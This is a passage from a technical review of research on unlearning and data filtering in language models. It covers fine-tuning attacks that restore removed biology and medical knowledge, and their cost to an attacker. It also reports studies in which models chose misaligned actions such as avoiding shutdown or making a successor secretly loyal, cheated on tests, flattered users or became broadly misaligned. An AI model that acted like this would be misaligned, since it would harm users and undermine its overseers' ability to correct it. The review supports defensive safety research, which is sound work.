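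## How much fine-tuning restores removed knowledge

RMU and similar edits leave knowledge in a model's weights, and fine-tuning can bring it back. To compare such edits with filtering the training data, researchers measure how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the removed knowledge. Even a model trained on no medical text can learn medicine from enough of it, so the natural baseline is a model that was never trained on the subject. If an edited model relearns the subject faster than this baseline learns it, the edited model has probably kept some of the knowledge. If it relearns equally slowly, the edit worked about as well as leaving the text out.

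Researchers define recovery differently. O'Brien and colleagues test the model on questions after a fixed amount of fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford fine-tune it until its loss on medical articles matches an unfiltered model's, as do Glarou and Jaggi. The loss is higher when the model gives less probability to the words that come next. The two tests can give very different results, because a model can predict much of the wording of medical articles without having learned much medicine.

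### 300 million tokens of biology text

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their 6.9-billion-parameter models by fine-tuning them on the WMDP-Bio papers. Each attack went through the papers twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 training steps (weight updates). The test questions are based on these papers, so the training text contained many of the answers. The filtered models still scored below the unfiltered model at the end. They withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected only by methods applied after training, such as circuit breaking.

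According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, inventors of those other defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers attacked the same defences, the best ones lasted only several hundred steps. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions didn't change. WikiText has little to do with those questions, so the recovered answers must have been in the weights already. This is some of the clearest evidence that circuit breaking only hides knowledge. It also means that a company that fine-tunes a circuit-broken model on its own documents could disable the safeguard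 by accident.

The filtered models were not the most resistant in one test, where the researchers added an optimised disturbance to the activations instead of changing the weights. This raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions but not on the cloze version. The researchers suspect the disturbance taught the models general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. Combining filtering with circuit breaking made the models more resistant to this attack, and perhaps slightly more resistant to fine-tuning.

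The attacks ended before the filtered models caught up, so the experiment gives only a lower limit on how much fine-tuning would restore the removed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues think other attacks would probably draw out more of it. They tested only knowledge, using questions, and their models had no chat training.

### How quickly RMU comes undone

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, until each one matched the unfiltered model's loss. They tested RMU as an alternative to filtering. The table shows how much fine-tuning the models with 1.8 billion parameters needed, as a multiple of the amount needed after RMU.

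| Method | Relearning cost relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token filtering by loss masking | 3 |
| Token filtering by removal | 13 |

Token removal took almost nine times as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering, which was only a little harder to undo than RMU. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for their document filter over circuit breaking, but the methods, subjects and tests were all different.

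Before fine-tuning, the RMU model was much worse at predicting medical text than any of the filtered models. During fine-tuning, its loss dropped steeply almost immediately, while the filtered models improved gradually. A developer who compared the models only before fine-tuning would have ranked RMU as the best at removing medical knowledge.

For every method, the fine-tuning needed to restore the removed knowledge was a smaller share of pretraining computation in larger models. This share fell fastest for RMU, so filtering's advantage over RMU grew with model size.

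### Confining a subject to weights that a developer can delete

Filtering depends on labels, which are often inaccurate. When O'Brien and colleagues' classifier is set to catch 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Data Filtering*). A developer must either discard a lot of harmless text or let some hazardous text through.

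Gradient routing, a method from 2024, trains the model on all the data but steers what it learns about the unwanted subject into a chosen set of weights, which the developer later deletes. Shilov and colleagues improved on this with selective gradient masking, which reserves a small part of every layer for that subject. In their experiments with 64-million-parameter models, that part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward units. The method treats three kinds of training text differently.

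| Training text | Weights the model uses | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget domain | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as retain domain | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

For text labelled as forget domain, the method first calculates the gradient for every weight, which gives the direction in which that weight should change to lower the loss. It then sets the gradient to zero for all weights outside the reserve:

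(g_forget, g_retain) → (g_forget, 0)

The older version of gradient routing blocked gradients at the activations instead. This distorted the training signal for the other weights and still let some weights outside the reserve learn from forget-domain text.

Training on retain-domain text with the reserved weights switched off teaches the rest of the network to work without them. After training, the developer permanently sets those weights to zero.

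The method's tolerance for bad labels depends on what happens to unlabelled text. If the classifier misses a passage about the unwanted subject, nothing forces the model to store what it learns from that passage in the reserved weights. But by then those weights already specialise in the subject. Shilov and colleagues found that such passages produced much larger relative gradients in the reserved weights than ordinary text did, even without masking. The pattern was much weaker in the other weights, and the researchers acknowledge that gradient size doesn't fully explain their results.

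### How much leaks out of the reserve

To measure this tolerance, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserve, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on the English stories plus 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of these two numbers leakage:

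965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

Filtering has a leakage of 100% by this definition, because the model trains normally on whatever the filter misses. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, given the concern that larger models will learn more from text that a filter misses, but all of these models were tiny.

The method reduces general ability somewhat. When the classifier missed 1% of the Spanish, the masked model predicted English only about as well as a filtered model that had completed 80% of its training, but it was worse at Spanish than that filtered model.

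Shilov and colleagues then trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to remove. They compared masking with a weak filter, which dropped only articles labelled as biology, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then fine-tuned each model, as an attacker would, on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

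| Method | Biology tokens until recovery |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The whole training corpus had about 137 million tokens labelled as biology. Undoing the masking therefore took two thirds as much biology text as the unfiltered model was trained on, so the weights can have retained little of the knowledge.

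Some of that resistance may come from the masked model being slightly worse at everything. To check, Shilov and colleagues stopped training filtered models early, when their general ability matched the masked model's, and attacked those too. In the later stages of the attack, the masked model did about the same as the weakly filtered one, so it is hard to argue that masking lasts longer than filtering.

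The masked model's advantage is that, before the attack, it was worse at biology than either filtered model but did better on medicine, chemistry and the environment than the strictly filtered one. Biology facts also appear in articles on those subjects, and the model seems to have stored many of them in the reserve. The method required the equivalent of about 5% or 6% more training computation, but it gives a developer two models from one training run, one with the reserve for trusted users and one without it for everyone else.

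### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Masking has to begin before pretraining, so it can't help a developer who has already trained a model. That developer can apply an ordinary unlearning method and then use distillation, which trains a student network to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tests this combination.

One of its experiments shows why editing the original network isn't enough. The researchers trained one model on both the forget domain and the retain domain, and another on the retain domain alone. They then fine-tuned the first to match the second's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they taught both models the forget domain, the first learned it much faster because its weights still held useful knowledge from the original training.

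A student model that starts from random weights has no leftover knowledge of the removed domain. It learns only from the teacher's outputs, and an unlearned teacher outputs little that is useful about that domain. The researchers tested this by removing Korean from a model that also knew English, and multiplication and division from one that could also add and subtract. They tried three unlearning methods, and distillation generally made the result more resistant to relearning. In some cases the student was nearly as resistant as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The relearning attacks ran for 500 steps, with up to 8 million tokens in the language test. In the arithmetic test, even a model that had never seen multiplication or division reached 50% under the attack, so no removal method could reasonably be expected to keep scores near zero.

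The unlearning step needs few labels. In the language experiment, the researchers labelled less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. A filter has to judge all of the data, but its developer doesn't label all of it by hand either, so distillation saves somewhat less labelling than this comparison suggests. Rathi and Radford's classifier, for example, needed only 8.2 million labelled tokens. An unlearned teacher does a similar job to that classifier if it behaves normally on most text and produces noise on the unwanted subject.

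Distillation also fails when the teacher's outputs still contain the knowledge. RMU suppressed arithmetic poorly in the teacher, and the student relearned it quickly. Knowledge can leak even when the text is harmless. Suppose a teacher has learned that a company has laboratories in two towns, one of them secret. When a sentence names the public one, the teacher also gives some probability to the secret one, and the student learns both. In a test with children's stories, a student remained vulnerable to relearning how to write about trees, although its teacher had unlearned it. Similarly, Tang and colleagues passed animal preferences between models through next-word probabilities.

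Training a new student takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of replacing it. This version, called UNDO, shrinks the weights, adds random noise, and then distils until the model regains 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain domain. More noise made the model more resistant to relearning but lengthened the training roughly in proportion. UNDO achieved about half the resistance that filtering provides, using around 30% of the computation needed to train from scratch.

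Adding UNDO to either of two unlearning methods made Google's Gemma 2 2B more resistant to relearning WMDP material. But the researchers had too little data and computation to fully restore the model's general performance. A company that already distils its models to make them cheaper to run could add the unlearning step at little extra cost.

### Training against the subject throughout pretraining

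Masking and distillation aim to leave a model as ignorant as if it had never read the text. DETER, the method that Glarou and Jaggi introduced in November 2026, makes it learn more slowly than an ignorant model would. They first filter out the documents that a classifier ranks as most medical, which make up 20% of all tokens. They then pretrain on the rest, but after every 50 ordinary steps they take one step on the most medical of the removed documents, with the sign reversed:

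θ ← θ + cη·∇L(θ)

Here θ is the weights, L the loss on medical text, η the ordinary learning rate and c the strength of the suppression. The formula leaves out the optimiser's adjustments. This step, called gradient ascent, increases the loss by adding the gradient, which an ordinary step would subtract. Gradient ascent on a finished model often damages its general abilities, but during pretraining the ordinary steps that follow can repair such damage.

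The table shows how many million tokens of PubMed text each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed articles.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering + RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

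At the largest model size, DETER took 20 times as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering alone. The amount needed to undo DETER rose more than fivefold from the smallest model to the largest, while the amount needed to undo document filtering fell slightly. General ability declined little. On biology questions, the largest DETER model lost less performance than the token-filtered model but more than the document-filtered one.

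The amount of fine-tuning needed to restore the knowledge again had little to do with how poorly a model did at first. At the largest model size, the RMU model did worst on medical questions before fine-tuning, but it took only 0.15 million tokens to restore the knowledge.

A comparison of two versions of DETER also shows that a higher loss before fine-tuning does not always make removed knowledge harder to relearn. Optimisers keep running averages of past gradients, and DETER normally keeps separate averages for ordinary training and for suppression. When the smallest model used one shared set, its loss on medical text before fine-tuning rose by 10.99, compared with 0.47 for separate sets. Nearly all the extra loss vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the medical knowledge was almost equally hard to relearn in both versions. The shared version also did much more harm to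 biology, where the loss rose by 25.60 instead of 0.57.

Glarou and Jaggi tried six other ways of suppressing medical knowledge, such as training the model towards uniform guesses, and none gave a better trade-off than gradient ascent. Starting the suppression 60% of the way through pretraining somewhat increased the fine-tuning needed to restore the knowledge, but in the 521-million-parameter model it also did more damage to knowledge of biology.

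DETER's advantage depends partly on the test. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest models to 0.08% of the length of pretraining, about 16 million tokens for the larger model. On medical questions, the DETER model stayed worse than the document-filtered model, but by the end it was no worse than the token-filtered model.

The token counts are also small in absolute terms: at roughly 7,000 tokens per research article, 2.09 million tokens is about 300 articles, and 0.10 million is about 15. Every model in the study reached the unfiltered model's loss within the attacker's budget. Glarou and Jaggi present DETER as a way to make relearning harder. They pretrained each model only once and used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject.

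### Why 15 articles and 300 million tokens can both be right

In one study, a filtered model recovered the removed knowledge after fine-tuning on 0.10 million tokens, while in another, the filtered models had not recovered it after 300 million. The result for Wikipedia biology falls between these two.

| Study | Parameters | Tokens to undo document filtering | Share of pretraining tokens | Test of recovery |
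|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | More than 305 million | More than 0.055% | Questions on WMDP-Bio |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | 85 to 92 million | 2.3% to 2.5% | Loss on Wikipedia biology |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | Loss on PubMed articles |

Model size can't explain most of the range. Glarou and Jaggi's 224-million-parameter model is about as large as Shilov and colleagues' model, and both studies used loss as the test, yet the amount of fine-tuning needed to restore the removed knowledge differs by a factor of about 700.

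A more likely reason is that the two unfiltered models weren't equally good at their tests. Shilov and colleagues' unfiltered model had trained on 137 million tokens of Wikipedia biology, and they tested it on more Wikipedia biology. Glarou and Jaggi's had trained on educational web pages, which contain medicine but mostly don't read like the PubMed articles it was tested on. Its loss on PubMed was therefore easier to match, and an attacker's first few articles would teach a filtered model the PubMed style that the unfiltered model lacked.

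As an invented example, suppose 5% of the tokens in medical articles depend on medical facts and the other 95% are the ordinary wording of research papers. At first the filtered model's loss is higher than the unfiltered model's by 3 on the facts and by 0.5 on the wording, an average gap of

0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.625

After a little practice with research papers, its loss on the wording might be 0.2 lower than the unfiltered model's. The gap is then

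0.05 × 3 − 0.95 × 0.2 = −0.04

The filtered model now has the lower loss, and it counts as recovered, but it hasn't learned a single fact.

A model can't use style to answer O'Brien and colleagues' questions, although it can answer some of them from clues in the options. Their filtered models also had more to learn to catch up, because their unfiltered model was larger and had trained on far more text. O'Brien and colleagues removed a narrow part of biology, whereas Glarou and Jaggi removed medicine in general. None of the teams tried their attack on another team's models, so these studies don't show how much each difference matters.

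The ratios within each study are easier to interpret, but they don't fully agree either. Token removal took almost nine times as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering in Rathi and Radford's study, but only about twice as much in Glarou and Jaggi's, although both fine-tuned on PubMed and measured the loss there. Model size may explain part of the difference, since the ratio rose from 1.3 to 2.2 as Glarou and Jaggi's models grew, and Rathi and Radford's largest model was bigger still. The filters also differed. Glarou and Jaggi chose how many tokens to remove so that general ability would match DETER's, while Rathi and Radford used the threshold at which their classifier was most accurate.

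Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model whose training documents they had already filtered, so the attacker had to overcome both methods. This may explain why RMU was harder to undo than document filtering in their study but easier in the other.

### Halving the biology in gpt-oss

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites two studies in which filtering did poorly. The first, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous material from the pretraining data for its gpt-oss models and also cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size.

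To see whether halving the biology data had any effect, Wallace and colleagues compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that scores similarly on general benchmarks and whose biology data was not cut. They first trained both models to stop refusing requests. The gpt-oss model then did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so the cut seems to have had little effect. The researchers add that an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on the missing biology text, since o4-mini had trained on it and did no better.

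This is weak evidence against filtering as a lasting safeguard. Training on half of the biology text still exposes a model to a great deal of biology, and far smaller gaps weakened Rathi and Radford's filter. The two OpenAI models may also differ in other ways. The comparison measures whether the cut lowered ability, not how much fine-tuning would restore it.

In a separate test at OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable in biology as possible, simulating an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computation. Its scores rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat the company's o3 model by one point on one test and scored lower on the others. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" threshold for biological risk,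 which means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It's unclear whether filtering contributed to this, because an unfiltered version might also have stayed below the threshold.

### A genome model and its missing viruses

The review's second example, on "niche science topics", appears to be *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, the DNA model trained without viruses that infect eukaryotes.

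Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on some of the missing viruses and tested it on others. When the fine-tuning data included other species from the test species' genus, less than one hour of training on a single graphics processor was enough for the model to predict the test species' sequences as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training data. When the researchers held out a whole genus, the model improved much less. In one family of viruses, its perplexity fell by about 20% but stayed above the level for harmless DNA. In another, it didn't fall significantly even after twice as many steps.

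They also tested whether the model could rank mutations by their measured effects. The average correlation between its ranking and laboratory results rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after fine-tuning that took 29 hours of processor time. This was still weak, but close to the correlation for ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. Without fine-tuning, linear probes on Evo 2's representations also predicted the effects of mutations, about as well as probes on a model trained on unfiltered data. Evo 2 presumably learned enough from other organisms' DNA for its representations to be useful for viruses too.

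These results are better evidence against filtering than the comparison with gpt-oss, because Wei and colleagues measured relearning. But closely related viruses have very similar sequences, so training on one gives a model much of the information required to predict another. Facts in a biology paper may not be as predictable from other papers. Wei and colleagues also used harmless DNA as the target, which is only a substitute for a comparison with an unfiltered Evo 2.

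### What the fine-tuning costs an attacker

Token counts measure an attacker's effort only indirectly. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and they point out that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run several thousand. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggests that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The computation required is therefore unlikely to stop a determined attacker by itself, even at 300 million tokens.

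O'Brien and colleagues think that text suitable for fine-tuning may be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though their material is fairly harmless, and an attacker would need experts to assemble a truly dangerous collection. Nobody knows how much the success of fine-tuning depends on the effort put into such a collection. Suitable data may be easier to get for genome models, because Wei and colleagues' results suggest that a few representative species can stand in for their relatives.

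## Removing dispositions rather than knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. The hypothesis rests on a difference in what a filtered model lacks. It can't know virology until someone supplies the missing information, but it can become rude after seeing some rude replies, because a model that has learned English already has the words.

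The groups that had filtered harmful text with poor results concluded more broadly that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues accept this for propensities but not for knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* makes nearly the same distinction, except that it groups niche scientific topics with toxicity as cases where filtering doesn't last.

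If the hypothesis is right, removing examples of bad behaviour from the training data should do little to prevent that behaviour, and further training should easily undo any benefit.

### Filtering harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on web text that they had scored for harmfulness from 0 to 5. They then gave every model the same instruction training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. After this training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which are unrelated to safety, and tested them again.

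| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Score 0 only | 43.8% |
| Score 0, plus rewritten text from scores 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on scores 4 and 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

The model trained only on the safest text answered more harmful requests than the unfiltered one. Maini and colleagues say it hadn't learned how to respond to unsafe material because it had never seen any. But the difference was a modest five points, and the filter was very broad. It removed everything that scored above 0, including factual knowledge as well as bad examples. Rathi and Radford used a narrower filter and found the opposite. Their models learned to refuse medical questions better when they had never seen medical words.

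The additions had a larger effect than the filter. A language model rewrote risky pages as educational ones. For example, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The most harmful pages became dialogues in which one speaker refuses a request and explains why. The moral education texts were articles based on those dialogues. Together, the additions roughly halved the number of harmful requests that the model answered, compared with no filtering.

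Maini and colleagues also tried marking harmful passages instead of removing them, by inserting a special warning token at random places in the text. When the model writes, the decoding procedure looks one token ahead and discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the warning token. This reduced the figure to about 8%, compared with about 30% when they introduced the token only during fine-tuning. The method depends on the model recognising harmful text, so the model has to keep the concept that a filter or an eraser would try to remove.

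O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on these models. Filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and prompts with several examples of harmful answers also broke their safeguards. Both results fit the hypothesis.

### Pretraining on toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that introduced RMU, went further in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* and deliberately added toxic text. They pretrained models with about a billion parameters on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, mixed with posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content. They kept the amount of clean text constant while raising the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and trained two models at each step.

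Their reasoning concerns the directions that represent concepts inside a model. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

Each v is a direction of length 1. If the directions for toxicity and medicine had an overlap of 0.6, for example, pushing an activation 10 units away from toxicity would also shift its medical component by 6 units. With an overlap of 0.1, the shift would be 1 unit. In a tiny transformer that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and it became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. A model that has seen little toxic text might therefore represent toxicity in a direction that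 it also uses for other things, which would make toxicity hard to remove without affecting them.

To reduce toxicity, Li and colleagues mainly used steering, which shifts the activations of 30 attention heads along directions found with probes. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful answers, supervised fine-tuning, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers. The table shows toxicity, from 0 to 100, on prompts about demographic groups from the ToxiGen test. The loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

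| Treatment | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

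The model trained with 4chan data starts out more toxic than the clean model but is less toxic after every treatment. With weak steering, it is less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and it predicts ordinary text much better. Raising the share of 4chan text above 10% made steering less effective again.

The advantage varies with the treatment and the test. The toxic data improved the result of supervised fine-tuning by less than two points. It brought no benefit on a second test, RealToxicityPrompts, where the clean model with strong steering scored 13.3 and the 4chan model with medium steering scored 14.3, at almost the same loss. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with optimised strings of tokens. Strong steering reduced the attack's success rate from about 80% of prompts for both models to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. With 200 prompts, chance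 could plausibly explain the difference between the steered models.

These results support the part of the hypothesis about propensities, since clean pretraining data didn't prevent toxic output. They also suggest that filtering can make toxicity harder to reduce later. The benefit of the toxic data persisted after fine-tuning and DPO, but the attacks changed only the prompts, not the weights.

### Filtering text about AI

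Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied a disposition that filtering did help with. They suspected that models learn how an AI should behave partly from stories and articles in which AIs deceive people or seize power. Their baseline was the unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model from O'Brien and colleagues' project, and they pretrained three others. For one, they used a blocklist to remove general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent machines, about 9% of the pretraining data. They trained the other two on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

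The test had 4,174 questions. Each one describes a situation and offers an AI assistant two actions, one of which, such as avoiding shutdown, is misaligned but useful for many goals. For instance, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to see whether the effect would carry over to them.

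| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 to 18 points, so the hypothesis is too strong if it means that filtering never works for dispositions. Filtering may have worked here because this disposition depends partly on knowledge. A model predicting what an AI assistant would do can draw on what it has read about AI assistants, and that material comes from a limited set of documents, unlike examples of rudeness. The test may also support this explanation, because choosing between two described actions is closer to predicting an AI's behaviour than to carrying it out.

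Adding good examples had a much larger effect than filtering, as Maini and colleagues also found. Combining the two worked about as well as adding the examples alone. The documents about misaligned AI had little effect, and the 51% rate is what a model would get by picking at random.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training, on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO. When a system prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline chose the misaligned action 34% of the time in covered situations, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. The model that had read about misaligned AIs also did better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that this may be the effect Li and colleagues described, in which early exposure to a behaviour makes it easier to train away.

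A developer who already has a base model doesn't need to start again, because adding the good examples only in the last 10% of pretraining gave most of the benefit. The approach reduced average scores on seven tests of general ability by at most four points. But removing or adding text by subject doesn't guarantee a well-behaved model. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic found in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

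### Asking for the unwanted trait

Sometimes a developer can't remove bad examples because they also teach something useful. A set of programming solutions may teach good syntax along with a habit of cheating on tests. Inoculation prompting keeps such examples and adds to each one an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait. After training, the developer drops the instruction, and the model shows the trait much less than if it had been trained without the instruction.

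Two groups published this idea at the same time under the same title. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. They put the instruction only on the Spanish half, and the model learned to answer in French.

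Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising. In ordinary training, the push to raise the score of the correct next word is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. Suppose the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 1%, so the push is 0.99. If the instruction raises the probability to 95%, the push falls to 0.05, and training does little to make Spanish the model's default. The instruction doesn't make the capitals less surprising, so the model still learns them.

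An experiment with invented facts supports this account. Tan and colleagues taught a model that an assistant named Alice writes in capitals and one named Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them. The wording of a prompt therefore matters only because of what it leads the model to expect.

The method also reduces emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model hostile or deceptive in general. Tan and colleagues used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three datasets, which greatly reduced the general misalignment while the models still learned the narrow task. A prompt of similar form that didn't mention any fault in the code had no such effect. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a report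 that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% when a production model was trained with reinforcement learning.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in the other *Inoculation Prompting*, tested four more traits:

- **Cheating on tests.** They trained Qwen 2 7B only on programs that passed the visible test and failed others. With two of the four inoculation prompts, it wrote more correct programs than before training.
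- **A spurious correlation.** Restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings in the training data and low ones in the test. A prompt stating the correlation recovered most of the accuracy that it had cost.
- **Sycophancy.** The training examples praised users who were always right, which taught the model to agree with wrong users too. Most prompts asserting that the user was correct reduced this.
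- **Toxicity.** Asking for "a very mean and disrespectful response" during training on hostile Reddit replies made the model's later replies less hostile.

The restaurant experiment addresses the same problem as reweighting and counterfactual examples without changing how often the concept and the label occur together. The developer only has to describe the correlation in words.

Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the prompt that brings out the trait most strongly before training. In four settings, this strength correlated with the later benefit at 0.57 to 0.90. The rule failed for the Qwen model, which had no instruction training and ignored the prompts. Small changes in wording could also matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy much more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

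The method also requires a developer to know about the trait in advance. In preliminary tests with toxicity and cheating, it seemed to work less well the longer training continued, perhaps because the model gradually lost its original understanding of the prompt. Two of the six models became more likely to show the trait when someone asked for it.

### When other prompts bring the trait back

The account based on surprise implies that the model barely learns the trait. The model might instead learn the trait fully, but only for prompts that resemble the one used in training. A test without that prompt can't distinguish these explanations.

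*Conditional misalignment* (2026) provides evidence for the second. In one experiment, fine-tuning made models identify themselves as Hitler, and the inoculation prompt asked for an answer a well-known 20th-century person might have given. Without a system prompt, no inoculated model identified as Hitler. With the inoculation prompt, 90% of answers identified the model as Hitler, and close paraphrases of the prompt also brought the identity back. A different inoculation prompt reduced misaligned answers from 11% to 6%, but the system prompt "Adopt a HHH LLM character", which asks the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, increased them significantly.

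Using an invented word in the inoculation prompt doesn't solve the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a misalignment score of 0.21 under the ordinary test prompt and between 0.38 and 0.51 under three prompts with cues related to the training. Negating the inoculation prompt or replacing its invented word with English synonyms often still produced misaligned behaviour, although the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. Tan and colleagues had similarly found that the prompt "You write insecure code" made their inoculated models broadly misaligned, although it hadn't appeared in training and contained no instruction to behave that way.

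*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes giving the inoculation prompt only to examples that contain the unwanted trait. Clean examples get various other prompts, including ones that negate the inoculation prompt. The training data then pairs "You write in capitals" with bad behaviour and "You do not write in capitals" with good behaviour, which should teach the model to distinguish the two prompts. The method requires clean examples and labels that separate them from the rest.

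*Shifting the Gradient* (2026) chooses each example's prompt at random from a small set and trains the model to predict both the prompt and the answer. Training on both suppressed accompanying traits more than training on the answer alone.

### Adding or blocking a direction during training

Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the logic of inoculation to the model's activations. During fine-tuning, it adds a fixed vector v for the unwanted trait to the activation h at one layer:

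h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. After training, the developer stops adding the vector. As a simplified example, suppose fitting the training answers requires a trait strength of 5 along v. In ordinary fine-tuning, the weights change until they supply it. If steering already supplies 5, the weights don't need to change to supply it, and the strength falls to zero when the steering stops. Ordinary steering against a trait instead leaves the trait in the weights and subtracts the vector whenever the model runs.

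Finding v starts with five pairs of system prompts written by a language model. In each pair, one prompt asks for the trait and the other asks for its opposite. The model under study answers the same questions with each prompt, and a judge keeps the pairs of answers that clearly differ in the trait. The vector v is the average difference between the activations for the two kinds of answer.

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) instead blocks the trait's directions during training:

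h ← h − QQᵀh

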